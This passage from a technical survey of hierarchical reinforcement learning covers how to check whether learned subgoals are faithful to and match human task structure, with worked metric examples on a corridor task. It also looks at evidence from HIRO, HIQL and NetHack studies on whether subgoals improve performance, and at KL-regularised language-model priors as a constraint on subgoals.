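Small errors in the boundaries can spoil the sub-policies. Shiarlis and colleagues compared TACO with a method that aligned each sketch with its recording before training the sub-policies. One version of that method labelled 93% of time steps correctly in the dialling task but never dialled a complete number. In 200 steps, a 7% error is 14 steps, or four or five at each of the three boundaries if the errors all fall there. The states just before and after a boundary look alike but require different actions, so a few mislabelled steps give a sub-policy contradictory training examples at the point where it should stop.

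Some subtask boundaries are ambiguous even to a person. In Kipf and colleagues' grid world, an agent whose subtask was to visit one object sometimes walked over another on the way, and the learned stopping rule could then end the subtask at the wrong object.

A sub-policy can also do part of the next subtask. If every corridor recording runs straight to cell 8, *key* can include the first step towards the door and still reproduce the recordings perfectly. Nothing in TACO's training then favours the correct boundary. Its results depended on recordings in which the same subtask led to different next steps, such as dialling the same digit before various others. Varying the order of the subtasks in demonstrations, and not only the starting positions, would therefore help.

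Finally, a list of subtasks that suits a person may not suit the agent. Andreas and colleagues note that their maze sketches always describe a working route but not always the shortest one, and an agent that follows the sketch cannot take a shorter route. TACO also requires the subtasks to occur in the listed order, a restriction that Shiarlis and colleagues hoped to relax.

In Montezuma's Revenge, 81 of Le and colleagues' 100 runs learned the first three subgoals within four million frames, but almost half did not learn the last one, which was to reach the door. The researchers attribute this to the length of that subgoal and suggest adding subgoals along the way. They also had to give the agent a single life per episode. Otherwise it could pick up the key, die and restart at the beginning of the room, which would make the third subgoal, walking back, unnecessary.

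## Measuring whether subgoals match human task structure

A sub-policy named "get wood" may do something else, and an option that matches a step a person would recognise may have no name. Researchers can test for a match in several ways, but the results often disagree because the tests measure different properties.

Many papers don't check whether learned subgoals match human task structure. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers 238 works on explaining agents, and only 55 of them (23%) include a user study. It lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which focus on interpretability. Klissarov and colleagues propose judging a hierarchy by how well it suits the problem and whether it is worth discovering, measured in reward, data and computation. However, a hierarchy could meet these criteria and still be uninterpretable to people.

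### Pictures and lists of subtasks

Much of the evidence that options are interpretable consists of pictures, such as maps of where each option runs and stops. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (2021), for example, compares methods by drawing the paths their skills take across a plane. Pictures can show that an option lasts for many steps and suggest that it matches a human subgoal, but researchers choose which runs and options to show. If 1% of meaningless options happened to look like something with a name, a person who searched 1,024 of them would find about ten. Machado and colleagues searched that many options for each Atari game. Showing a random sample, and the same pictures for an untrained agent, would make the evidence stronger.

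Other papers list subtasks. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) gives the agent a set of subtask names and a function that detects when it has completed one. The manager learns the order, and the researchers present these sequences as evidence of interpretability. The names are easy to read because people supplied them. However, any agent that completed the subtasks in the same order would produce the same list, even one without a manager.

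*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) bases its claim of interpretability on the form of the model. The agent learns rules such as "if an item is on the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front", each with a probability equal to the share of recorded cases in which it held. A reader can therefore check the rules against the agent's experience, but this does not test whether people understand a long set of rules.

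### Option length and usage

The simplest numbers are the average length of an option and its usage entropy, which measures how evenly the agent uses its options:

$$H(O)=-\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$$

Here p(o) is the share of steps during which option *o* runs. The entropy is 0 if one option runs at every step and 1 bit if two options share the steps equally. Both numbers help detect collapse, but they measure only how long options last and how evenly they are used. Two options that alternate at every step have the maximum usage entropy of 1 bit, although each lasts only one action.

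### Scores against labelled steps

To measure correspondence, a researcher needs a person's labels. In the corridor, a person would label the ten steps KKKKDDDGGG, for key, door and goal. The mutual information between the options O and the labels L is

$$I(O;L)=H(L)-H(L\mid O)$$

DIAYN maximises the same quantity, but between skills and states instead of options and a person's labels. The labels have an entropy of

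$$H(L)=-(0.4\log_2 0.4+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.3\log_2 0.3)=1.57\text{ bits}$$

The calculation then depends on how much uncertainty about the label is left once the option is known:

- For the record 1111222333, the option determines the label, so nothing is left and the two share all 1.57 bits.
- For 1111122222, option 1 covers four K steps and one D, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Option 2 covers two D steps and three G, with an entropy of 0.97. Each runs half the time, so the average is 0.85, and the shared information is 1.57 − 0.85 = 0.72 bits.
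- For 1212121212, option 1 covers KKDDG and option 2 covers KKDGG. Each has an entropy of 1.52 bits, which leaves 0.05 bits shared.
- For a single option, all the uncertainty is left and the shared information is 0.

All four agents make the same ten moves and earn the same return of 0.39. They would also tie on Kipf and colleagues' reconstruction score, the share of recorded actions that the worker reproduces.

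If a coin toss chose between two options at each step, the resulting record would share 0.20 bits with these labels on average, because short records contain accidental patterns. The 0.05 bits for the alternating record are therefore not evidence of even a weak match. Researchers should compare a score with the score expected from random options.

The table adds two scores that *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses to evaluate a method that divides video-game recordings into skills. The first is the share of steps with the correct label. Since option numbers are arbitrary, the table pairs each option with at most one label, in whichever way gives the highest share. The second is an F1 score, which combines the share of proposed segments that are correct with the share of labelled segments found. A proposed segment is correct if it overlaps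 the matching labelled segment by more than 50%. Overlap here is the number of steps in both segments divided by the number in at least one.

| Record | Average length | Usage entropy | Shared information | Correct steps | Segment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111222333 | 3.3 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1111122222 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 1212121212 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 40% | 0 |
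| 1111111111 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Ten different options | 1 | 3.32 | 1.57 | 30% | 0 |

Ten one-step options get a perfect mutual information score because each option occurs with only one label. Mutual information does not penalise cutting a task too finely, so a paper that reports it should also report option lengths. Harvey and colleagues warn that the share of correct steps is sensitive to imbalance between labels. A single option scores 40% just because four of the ten steps are spent fetching the key, and would score 90% if fetching the key took nine-tenths of the episode.

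Scoring only exact boundary matches can even reverse the order. The record 1111122222 has one boundary, a step after the key, so it matches neither true boundary and scores 0. The alternating record has nine boundaries, including both true ones, and gets an F1 of 0.36. Kipf and colleagues optionally allow a tolerance in their F1 score, and a tolerance of one step would raise the first record's score to 0.67.

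Calculating the score separately for each episode can also hide inconsistency between episodes. Suppose option 1 fetches the key and option 2 opens the door in half the episodes, and they trade roles in the other half. The score is 1.57 bits for each episode alone but only 0.88 bits for all the episodes together, because either option could then be doing either subtask.

Some researchers use the words of an instruction as labels for skills. In *LISA* (2022), a manager reads an instruction, such as one to close a drawer, and picks one of a fixed set of skill codes every few steps. The worker sees the code and recent observations but not the instruction. The paper shows which words go with each of 20 codes, and that the mutual information between codes and language rises during training. *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning* (2024) plots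 the same kind of curve for four methods and finds a larger rise when the system also learns to recover the instruction from the skills. Part of the training in both papers encourages this link, so the curves mainly confirm that the training worked. They don't show whether the worker does what the words describe.

### Probes and decoders

When the manager's subgoals are vectors, a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the subtask label from the vector. A decoder, like the one in Director, turns the vector into a picture. Both methods show what information a subgoal contains, which is one way it can match human task structure.

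But the worker may not use that information. In the corridor, the label depends only on whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. A probe could predict every label from any vector that records those two facts, including one inside an agent with no hierarchy. A fairer test would train the same probe on the agent's state and count only what the subgoal adds. In this corridor, the subgoal could add nothing, because the state already determines the label.

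A related approach scores individual units of a network. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) adapts the mutual information gap, which measures how much more the best unit reveals about a factor of the behaviour than the second-best unit. The metric divides this difference by the factor's entropy, so a score of 1 means only one unit is informative.

The corridor's three options can serve as the units. In the record 1111222333, knowing whether option 1 is running gives all 0.97 bits of information about whether a step belongs to the key. Knowing whether option 2 is running still gives 0.28 bits, because a door step cannot also be a key step. The gap score is therefore (0.97 − 0.28)/0.97, or 0.71, even though the options match the labels perfectly. To correct this, the paper subtracts any information that a unit carries only through the factor it represents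 best, which removes the 0.28 bits and raises the score to 1.

### Changing the subgoal

None of these tests can establish faithfulness, since the subgoal and the behaviour can match even if the worker ignores the subgoal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which proposes readable reports between the levels of a hierarchy, similarly acknowledges that it is unclear how to make sure such reports reflect reality instead of offering "rationalizations". To test whether the worker uses the subgoal, an experimenter has to change the subgoal and leave everything else the same.

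Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 3 and has just picked up the key. The experimenter chooses at random among three subgoals: return to cell 0, stay in cell 3, or open the door. Three workers might respond as follows:

| Worker | Requests carried out | Information shared by request and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does what it is told | 3 of 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Always opens the door | 1 of 3 | 0 bits |
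| Follows a private code with the three meanings shuffled | 0 of 3 | 1.58 bits |

The shared information measures whether the subgoal influences the worker, and the success rate measures whether the worker does what the subgoal says. A test of faithfulness needs to compare the success rate with the one-in-three rate of a worker that ignores its instructions. If the experimenter asked only for the open door, the first two workers would look the same.

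*LISA* reports a test of this kind, which switched off the manager and gave the worker code 14 for a whole episode. The words associated with this code suggested closing a drawer, and the worker did so with what the paper calls a high degree of success, across several starting positions and training runs. This is better evidence of faithfulness than Vezhnevets and colleagues offer for FuN, because the words supplied the expected meaning before the test, whereas they interpreted FuN's goals only after watching what the goals did. However, the paper describes only one code in detail. Running the other codes from the same positions would show how often the drawer closes without code 14.

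An intervention can also make a worker look less faithful to its subgoals than it is. A worker that fails to open a door because it has no key has not ignored the subgoal, so experimenters should request only outcomes that are possible. A subgoal that the manager would never choose in that state may also be unlike anything in the worker's training. Failing to reach such a subgoal limits how far a person can control the agent, but it does not show that the worker ignores its usual subgoals. Experimenters should therefore report results for familiar and unfamiliar subgoals separately.

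### Asking people

The easiest way to measure a person's understanding is to ask for a prediction. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants taught a robot to navigate a grid and watched five examples of what it had learned. To test their high-level understanding, they predicted which goal, if any, the robot would reach from five random starting points. To test their low-level understanding, they predicted its individual actions. The same division would suit a hierarchical agent, since people could predict the subgoal's outcome and the worker's moves separately.

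*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had participants watch a simulated search and rescue, judge whether a written explanation was reasonable and helpful, and say what the agent would do next according to the explanation. The last answer shows whether the explanation gives readers a definite expectation. Checking whether the explanation is correct requires comparing that expectation with what the agent does next.

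Two studies come close to testing the boundaries and order of subtasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants had to identify what triggered driving agents to switch from one policy to another, for example from normal driving to trying to hit other cars. The researchers had built the switch, so they knew the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion about where the task divides.

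*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of what several agents do together. Twenty participants each used both these summaries and a baseline that highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks, and they answered questions about coordination better with the summaries. The paper suggests that the baseline may mislead because the most likely sequences for individual agents may not be the most likely combination. For example, two robots that never enter the same room might each visit the kitchen first more often than any other room, and the baseline would then show both starting there. A separate study with 21 participants tested the paper's method of answering users' questions.

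Ratings of an agent's behaviour are weaker evidence about its hierarchy, because a flat agent that behaved the same way would deserve the same rating. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants in one test environment watched six videos, three of agents trained with hierarchical rewards and three of agents trained with flat ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent's behaviour matched a written specification.

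The most detailed study of subgoals as explanations comes from Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. Their 105 participants, recruited online, played a game about running a restaurant kitchen in seven groups of 15. One group had no adviser. The other six received one of three kinds of advice, from an adviser that was either always right or right about 85% of the time:

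- The bare action, such as "Chop the tomato."
- The action with the steps or meals it could serve, such as the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger.
- The action with its subgoal, meaning the one meal it was for, such as the salad.

All three groups with the unreliable adviser followed its good advice at similarly high rates. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice than either of the other two, and the differences were statistically significant in one of the two games. In a final game without an adviser, both groups that had seen subgoals delivered meals with significantly less delay than the group that had received bare actions from the unreliable adviser. In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short videos and chose the subgoal explanations significantly more often than either alternative.

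These results show that a readable subgoal can help people spot mistakes, but the study's design favoured subgoals. The researchers created each bad recommendation by replacing the correct action with one for a later meal, and naming the meal probably makes that kind of mistake easiest to notice. They also defined the subgoals in advance and used a planner to supply the advice. Das and colleagues tested only novices over a short period, and suggest combining their explanations with methods that discover subgoals automatically.

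### More than one right answer

Scoring subgoals against labels assumes that the labels are right. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) considered asking people to mark subtasks in recordings of experts, but rejected this as expensive and noted that the definition of a subtask is unclear. Harvey and colleagues generate their labels with a program that detects changes such as a new item in the player's inventory, and point out that these "ground truth" labels are not universal truths. For the same Minecraft recordings, they made one set of labels with 44 skills and another with 14 broader categories.

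That choice can change which method scores higher. Suppose a second person divides the corridor into two subgoals, getting through the door and walking to the goal, and labels it AAAAAAABBB. The record 1111222333 now has 70% of its steps correct, because only one of its first two options can match A. The record 1111122222, which had 70% against the first person's labels, now has 80%. A researcher could avoid this by collecting labels from several people, measuring how much they agree and reporting a score for each level of detail.

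Disagreement between people also limits how high a method can reasonably score. Hussonnois and colleagues cite research in cognitive psychology showing that people readily sort behaviours into basic categories, such as running, without training. Two people may still label the same recording differently. If they disagreed on 30% of the steps, a method that matched one of them on 70% would be doing as well as the other person.

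Some useful subgoals may also have no name. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent can define a subgoal as any combination of sensor readings that makes its later goals easier to reach. "The agent has picked up an item of type 2" is easy to put into words, but a precise and useful combination of four or five readings might not be. Options that stop one cell beyond a doorway, or at an arbitrary point that many routes cross, have the same problem. Scoring subgoals against human labels would count these as errors.

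A prediction test avoids this problem because a person can learn what an option does without having a word for it. A researcher could show people several examples of where an option starts and stops, then ask them where it will stop from new starting points. If the researcher also sets the option by hand, the same trial tests whether the worker follows it. An option that always stops one cell past the doorway would pass the prediction test, even though its boundary never matches a label.

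## Whether meaningful subgoals improve performance

Options may not help an agent learn faster, even when a person can predict where each one will stop. Performance matters for interpretability because training on reward favours meaningful subgoals only if they raise the return or speed up learning. To test this, researchers have compared flat agents with hierarchies whose subgoals a person chose.

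### Doorway options in the four rooms

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent options for walking to each doorway of the four-room grid. The doorways are the subgoals a person would probably choose. The agent started in the upper left room and earned a reward only at a goal near the lower right corner.

Jong and colleagues began by questioning earlier evidence that options improve performance. Methods that discover subgoals often train the resulting options by experience replay, which repeats value updates on stored steps. They trained three agents with Q-learning for 20 episodes. One then received doorway options trained by replay, one replayed its experience for the same number of updates without creating any options, and one continued with Q-learning as before. Replay alone improved performance as much as the options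 did.

An agent that had the doorway options from the start learned more slowly than one without them. Until it first finds the goal, all its estimates are zero and it chooses at random. In an ordinary cell, four of its eight choices are options that walk it to a doorway, and every doorway is at least five steps from the goal. From a doorway, it has a 1 in 28 chance of picking five single actions in a row, and those actions must also go in the right direction. The same options sped up learning when the agent received them only after 20 episodes, or when it could not use them in the room with the goal.

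The options made no difference to agents with optimistic estimates, which assume that anything untried is good until experience shows otherwise. Even when one option led straight to the goal, the agent still had to try every worse action often enough to lower that action's estimate. Options did help an agent that was restricted to options outside the goal's room and to single actions inside it. This reduced the number of states it had to learn about from 104 to roughly two dozen, but the designer had to know which room contained the goal.

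### Four explanations for a hierarchy's advantage

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum and colleagues examined deep networks on harder tasks. A simulated ant had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor (AntMaze), push an obstacle aside to reach a target (AntPush), or push a small block to a target, either in the open (AntBlock) or through a corridor (AntBlockMaze). Each method had five runs of 10 million steps. HIRO, which sets observable states as goals, did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers set out four possible reasons:

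| | Decisions last several steps | Decisions have a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward reaches earlier decisions faster | The value of moving somewhere is easier to learn than the value of a joint torque |
| Exploration | Random choices carry the ant further | Random destinations are more useful to try than random torques |

Holding each action for longer can take a randomly exploring agent farther. An agent that takes 100 unit steps left or right at random typically ends up about 10 units from where it began. If it keeps each randomly chosen direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 units away after the same 100 steps.

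HIRO's manager normally learns from ten-step stretches and sets a new goal every ten steps. Nachum and colleagues varied these two lengths separately. In training, any stretch longer than one step was enough, and this mattered most in AntMaze and AntPush. Holding goals for longer during exploration tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Even an agent that changed its goal at every step often made some progress, so duration did not fully explain the hierarchy's advantage.

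To separate training from exploration, the researchers added a flat "shadow" agent that learned alongside HIRO. Each of its training batches drew 70% from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchy's. It therefore learned from the hierarchy's exploration, but only about joint torques. They also tried training it with multi-step rewards, which add up the rewards from several steps before adding a value estimate. In the corridor, three-step rewards would carry the goal's value back to the first move on the fourth run instead of the tenth.

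With three-step rewards, the shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze. A flat agent with three-step rewards but no data from the hierarchy still failed. Learning in terms of meaningful actions therefore had a negligible effect once the agent had good data, and the training benefit of longer decisions came from multi-step rewards.

Nachum and colleagues then built two ways for flat agents to explore on their own:

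- In Explore & Exploit, one agent learns from the task's reward and another learns to reach randomly drawn positions. Every few steps, the program picks which of them acts, choosing the task agent 80% of the time.
- In Switching Ensemble, five agents all learn from the task's reward, and the program picks one at random every few steps.

The two flat methods, Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble, used three-step rewards. Explore & Exploit matched HIRO, the hierarchical method, on three of the four tasks, all but AntBlockMaze. Switching Ensemble matched it on all but AntPush. Switching less often than every step nearly always helped. Using separate networks for the different policies also helped HIRO and both flat methods, and that benefit does not depend on what the goals mean.

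The researchers conclude that meaningful actions do help exploration, citing the success of Explore & Exploit. The evidence is less direct than the shadow experiment, because they did not compare random positions with random points in a meaningless goal space. Switching Ensemble, which uses no goals, also did well in three tasks. The researchers fixed HIRO's goals as changes in the ant's x and y coordinates, so the study measures the contribution of a well-chosen goal space, not of subgoals that an agent discovers. It also does not test transfer to new tasks, which Nachum and colleagues name as a possible benefit of hierarchy.

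### Reusing options on new tasks

The crafting results of Andreas and colleagues remain good evidence that sub-policies tied to subtask names can transfer to new tasks. But a reused skill can also limit an agent's performance. For example, Klissarov and colleagues note that a pre-trained skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

Wan and Sutton tested whether the two options their agent had learned from 20 goals in the four-rooms environment speed up planning for new goals. They froze the options, learned a model of where each one leads, and counted the operations needed to compute nearly optimal values for 16 other goals. Sets of options that scored better on the training goals typically needed fewer operations on the new ones, and the best learned sets matched the pair designed by hand.

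Options must save many planning steps to make up for the computation they add. Each sweep over the grid covers every choice in each of 104 states and every state it might lead to, which takes 104 × 104 operations per choice. Adding two options to the four single actions increases the computation per sweep by 50%, so the options must cut the number of sweeps by more than a third. Adding eight options triples the computation per sweep. When Wan and Sutton learned eight options, many runs needed more than 17 million operations, although learning which options to consider in each state reduced that number considerably. Jong and colleagues describe a similar result from 1998, in which planning with a suitable set of options alone was much faster than planning with single actions, but planning with both could be much slower.

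In these experiments, options performed better when they were reusable and ended in predictable places. Those places are often, but not always, where a person would divide the task.

### Distant goals without exploration

*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) points out that hierarchies help even agents that learn from fixed recordings, so improving exploration cannot be their only benefit. In a large ant maze, a hierarchical method called HIQL reached the goal in 90% of attempts, while a flat policy based on the same kind of value estimates reached it in 16%.

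Subgoals can help partly because a distant goal gives almost no information about which action is better. Suppose an agent earns 1 on reaching a goal 500 steps away, with a discount of 0.99. Moving one step closer is worth only 0.00013 more than moving one step further away, so a small error in the value estimates can hide the difference. For a subgoal 25 steps away, the difference is 0.016, about 118 times as large. Zhou and Kao therefore trained a flat policy that used a manager's subgoals to judge its actions. It succeeded 55% of the time, which still left a large gap.

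They attribute much of the rest to the recordings, which contain good actions for nearby subgoals far more often than for distant goals. Their method first trains a worker to reach states that occur soon after the current one in the same recording. It then trains a flat policy, which sees only the final goal, to imitate the worker, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to that goal. The finished agent has no manager and sets no subgoals. The table shows its success rates on five of the 20 test sets.

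| Task | Flat policy | Hierarchy (HIQL) | Flat policy trained with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and buttons | 42% | 38% | 63% |

In all 20 comparisons, the flat policy trained with subgoals was at most three percentage points behind HIQL and was often far ahead. Subgoals therefore helped training for a reason other than exploration, but the agent did not need them afterward. The hierarchy itself did worse than an ordinary flat policy on some robot-arm tasks.

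*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) distinguishes two ways a hierarchy shortens the horizon. Value estimates propagate over a shorter distance, and a policy aims less far ahead. Multi-step rewards do only the first, which may be why they were enough for Nachum and colleagues' shadow agent but not for agents that must learn about distant goals from recorded data.

### Hierarchies trained for billions of steps

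Long tasks do not always require a hierarchy. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had no manager, although a match takes thousands of decisions. Hierarchical methods were also too slow to train on a comparable scale. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that trains about 35 times faster than existing hierarchical methods. It was used to train agents on 30 billion frames of NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people tens of thousands of turns to win. These agents clearly outperformed agents without a hierarchy.

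In that method, the manager picks one reward from a list that a person wrote, and the worker pursues it for a while. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, let the manager mix the rewards instead. The five rewards were for revealing more of the map, going up a level, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. Over 40 billion steps and five runs, this agent learned more slowly at first, overtook the others after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest return. It found one branch of the dungeon, which requires going back upstairs, about twice as often as the next best agent. It also beat flat agents, including one that had some of the same rewards added to its usual reward.

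The researchers then tested whether the manager's advantage came from looking further ahead. A discount of 0.99 gives an agent a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and 0.9995 gives it roughly 2,000. Changing the manager's discount had little effect, and even with a discount close to 0.99 the hierarchy outperformed the best flat agent, which used 0.9995. The worker kept a discount of 0.999 throughout, so it could still plan about 1,000 steps ahead. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from exploration, because the manager can adjust the mix of rewards during the game. Their tests provide stronger evidence against the longer-horizon explanation than for the exploration one.

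### How much pressure there is to keep subgoals meaningful

Restricting an agent to readable options has a cost that grows with time. Matthews and colleagues cite a theorem of Fruit and Lazaric from 2017 about regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the agent chooses only among a set of options Ω and makes *m* decisions over *T* steps, its regret is

$$\text{Regret}(M,T)=\text{Regret}(M_\Omega,m)+T\,\big(V^*_M-V^*_{M_\Omega}\big)$$

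M is the original task and M_Ω is the same task with only the options available. The first term is the loss from learning which options to use, and it is usually smaller than the loss from learning with single actions because there are fewer decisions. The last term is the loss that remains at every step even when the options are used as well as possible. If options save 1,000 points during learning but lose 0.01 points per step, the two cancel out after 100,000 steps.

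Making options more flexible can reduce this loss in performance, but it may also make them harder to interpret. When the manager in NetHack could pick only one named reward at a time, adding rewards to the list lowered performance, but when it could mix them, adding rewards generally raised performance. Matthews and colleagues point out that, with mixing, no single reward needs to produce sensible behaviour on its own. With five rewards and three possible weights for each, the manager has 243 combinations, and it is harder to predict behaviour from "explore, eat a little and ignore armour" than from "explore".

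Zhou and Kao found a similar conflict in the giant mazes. HIQL failed to learn anything useful when its manager had to predict subgoals as full observations, so it worked only with compressed vectors, which a person would need a decoder to read. But those vectors limited the worker's performance, and the flat policy did better when it trained on full observations.

Any pressure that exploration puts on subgoals to be meaningful is also likely to fade. Meaningful goals help an agent find reward, but the shadow agent shows that a flat learner can often learn the task once it has good data. If the worker later stops following the manager's goals and still earns the same return, the task reward won't correct it. HIRO's goals kept their meaning because its design fixed their coordinates and rewarded the worker for reaching them, so a designer who wants subgoals to stay readable would have to keep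 such constraints in place after the agent has learned the task.

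## Pretrained language as a constraint on subgoals

Pretraining on text from outside the task provides one constraint that a designer can keep in place. A language model is a neural network pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and it assigns a probability to every sentence. As a response to a request for the steps through the corridor, "get the key, open the door, walk to the goal" is far more probable than a list of cell numbers or a string of unrelated words. Researchers call these starting probabilities the model's prior. Even before it receives any reward, a manager built on a language model therefore favours subtasks that people describe, but further training can weaken that preference.

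### Weighing the prior against the reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training on reward alone. The best policy then puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on whichever texts tie for it. The model loses variety and often fluency, and this would happen even if the reward were perfect. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

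$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *x* is a text, r(x) is its reward and π₀ is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log π(x)/π₀(x) over the texts that the trained model writes, and is 0 if the model has not changed. The constant β sets the price of changing. (It has nothing to do with an option's termination function, which has the same symbol.) The policy that maximises J is

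$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β[log π\*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z]. Putting this into J cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of 0 when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so *x* can also stand for a complete record of subgoals and actions.

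Dividing the formula for one decomposition A by the formula for another, B, removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose A is readable and 1,000 times as probable as B under the prior, while B is opaque but earns 0.1 more reward.

| β | Factor from the reward | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 905 to 1 for the readable one |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 368 to 1 for the readable one |
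| 0.02 | 0.0067 | 6.7 to 1 for the readable one |
| 0.01 | 0.000045 | 22 to 1 for the opaque one |

The two are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 1,000, or about 0.0145. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

If A and B earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 for any β above zero. Reward alone could not settle which names the corridor's three options get, because all six ways of assigning them have the same return, so even a small penalty is enough to keep the ordinary names. A private code would also require both levels to change. The manager would have to write "door" when the subgoal was the key, and a worker that is also a language model would have to take "door" to mean the key. If the prior odds against each change are 1,000 to 1, the odds against both are a million to 1, with no gain in reward.

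However, the relevant odds are those of the readable decomposition against all the opaque ones combined. If there were 10,000 opaque decompositions, each 1,000 times less probable than the readable one but equal to it in reward, the trained manager would choose an opaque one ten times as often as the readable one.

The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, however, that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues add that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

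### Sentences as goals

Researchers used sentences as a goal space before they could rely on large pretrained models. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated table of coloured objects that an agent could push around. The manager picked an instruction about how the objects should be arranged, and the worker had five steps to carry it out. A program checked whether the instruction was true of the scene, and the worker earned a reward of 1 when its action made the instruction true.

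A sentence can leave out irrelevant details, so "red ball in front of blue cube" describes many different scenes. But there is no useful measure of how close a scene is to satisfying a sentence, so a worker that gets halfway earns no reward. The researchers therefore relabelled past attempts with instructions the worker had happened to satisfy. If the worker failed to put the red ball in front of the blue cube but left a green ball behind the cube, they stored the attempt as a success at "green ball behind blue cube".

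They trained the worker separately from any manager, starting with 600 instructions, and counted how many it completed in 100 steps. In one comparison, they replaced each sentence with a vector that didn't preserve its division into words, but from which another network could reconstruct the sentence perfectly. They also held out some instructions, either at random or by keeping the word "red" out of the first half of every training sentence.

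| Worker's instructions | Random split: trained | Random split: new | "Red" held back: trained | "Red" held back: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Vectors | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

These counts are also evidence of faithfulness, because the instructions did not come from a manager that had adapted to the worker. The worker could follow some sentences containing a word in a position it had never seen, though it completed far fewer of them. Using a code number for each instruction worked as well as using sentences when there were few instructions, but worse as the number of instructions grew.

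The language agent, guided by a manager, learned all three of the main arrangement tasks. A flat agent learned two, and neither HIRO nor option-critic learned a reasonable policy. These results come from three runs each, and only the language agent had a program that determined which sentences were true. The manager chose its instructions from lists of 80 or 240 that suited the environment rather than writing its own, and an attempt to generate them with a language model ran into significant difficulties. The researchers call the manager interpretable because its choices are sentences, but they did not test whether people understood it.

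Large pretrained models made it practical to choose skills based on a request in ordinary language. SayCan (Ahn and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes how SayCan's language model carries out a person's command by combining existing robot skills, with no further training. Those skills came from large collections of human demonstrations and from rewards that people programmed. The language model therefore helped to choose among named skills, but people still had to make sure that each skill matched its name.

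### Skills that language models help to design

MaestroMotif hands much of that work to language models. A person names and describes the skills, and the system turns each description into a complete option. In NetHack, the dungeon game, the researchers chose five. The Discoverer explores and fights, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs down or up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. Training then has four stages:

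1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, compares pairs of moments from recorded games and picks the one that better fits a skill's description. A reward function learns from these choices.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, turns the person's account of when each skill should start and stop into Python code.
3. The larger model also writes a temporary manager from a short description, such as alternating between going up and down and trading whenever a shopkeeper appears.
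4. The skills learn by reinforcement learning from their own rewards while the temporary manager switches between them.

In the first stage, the reward function *r* learns to predict the model's choices through

$$P(s_1\succ s_2)=\frac{e^{r(s_1)}}{e^{r(s_1)}+e^{r(s_2)}}$$

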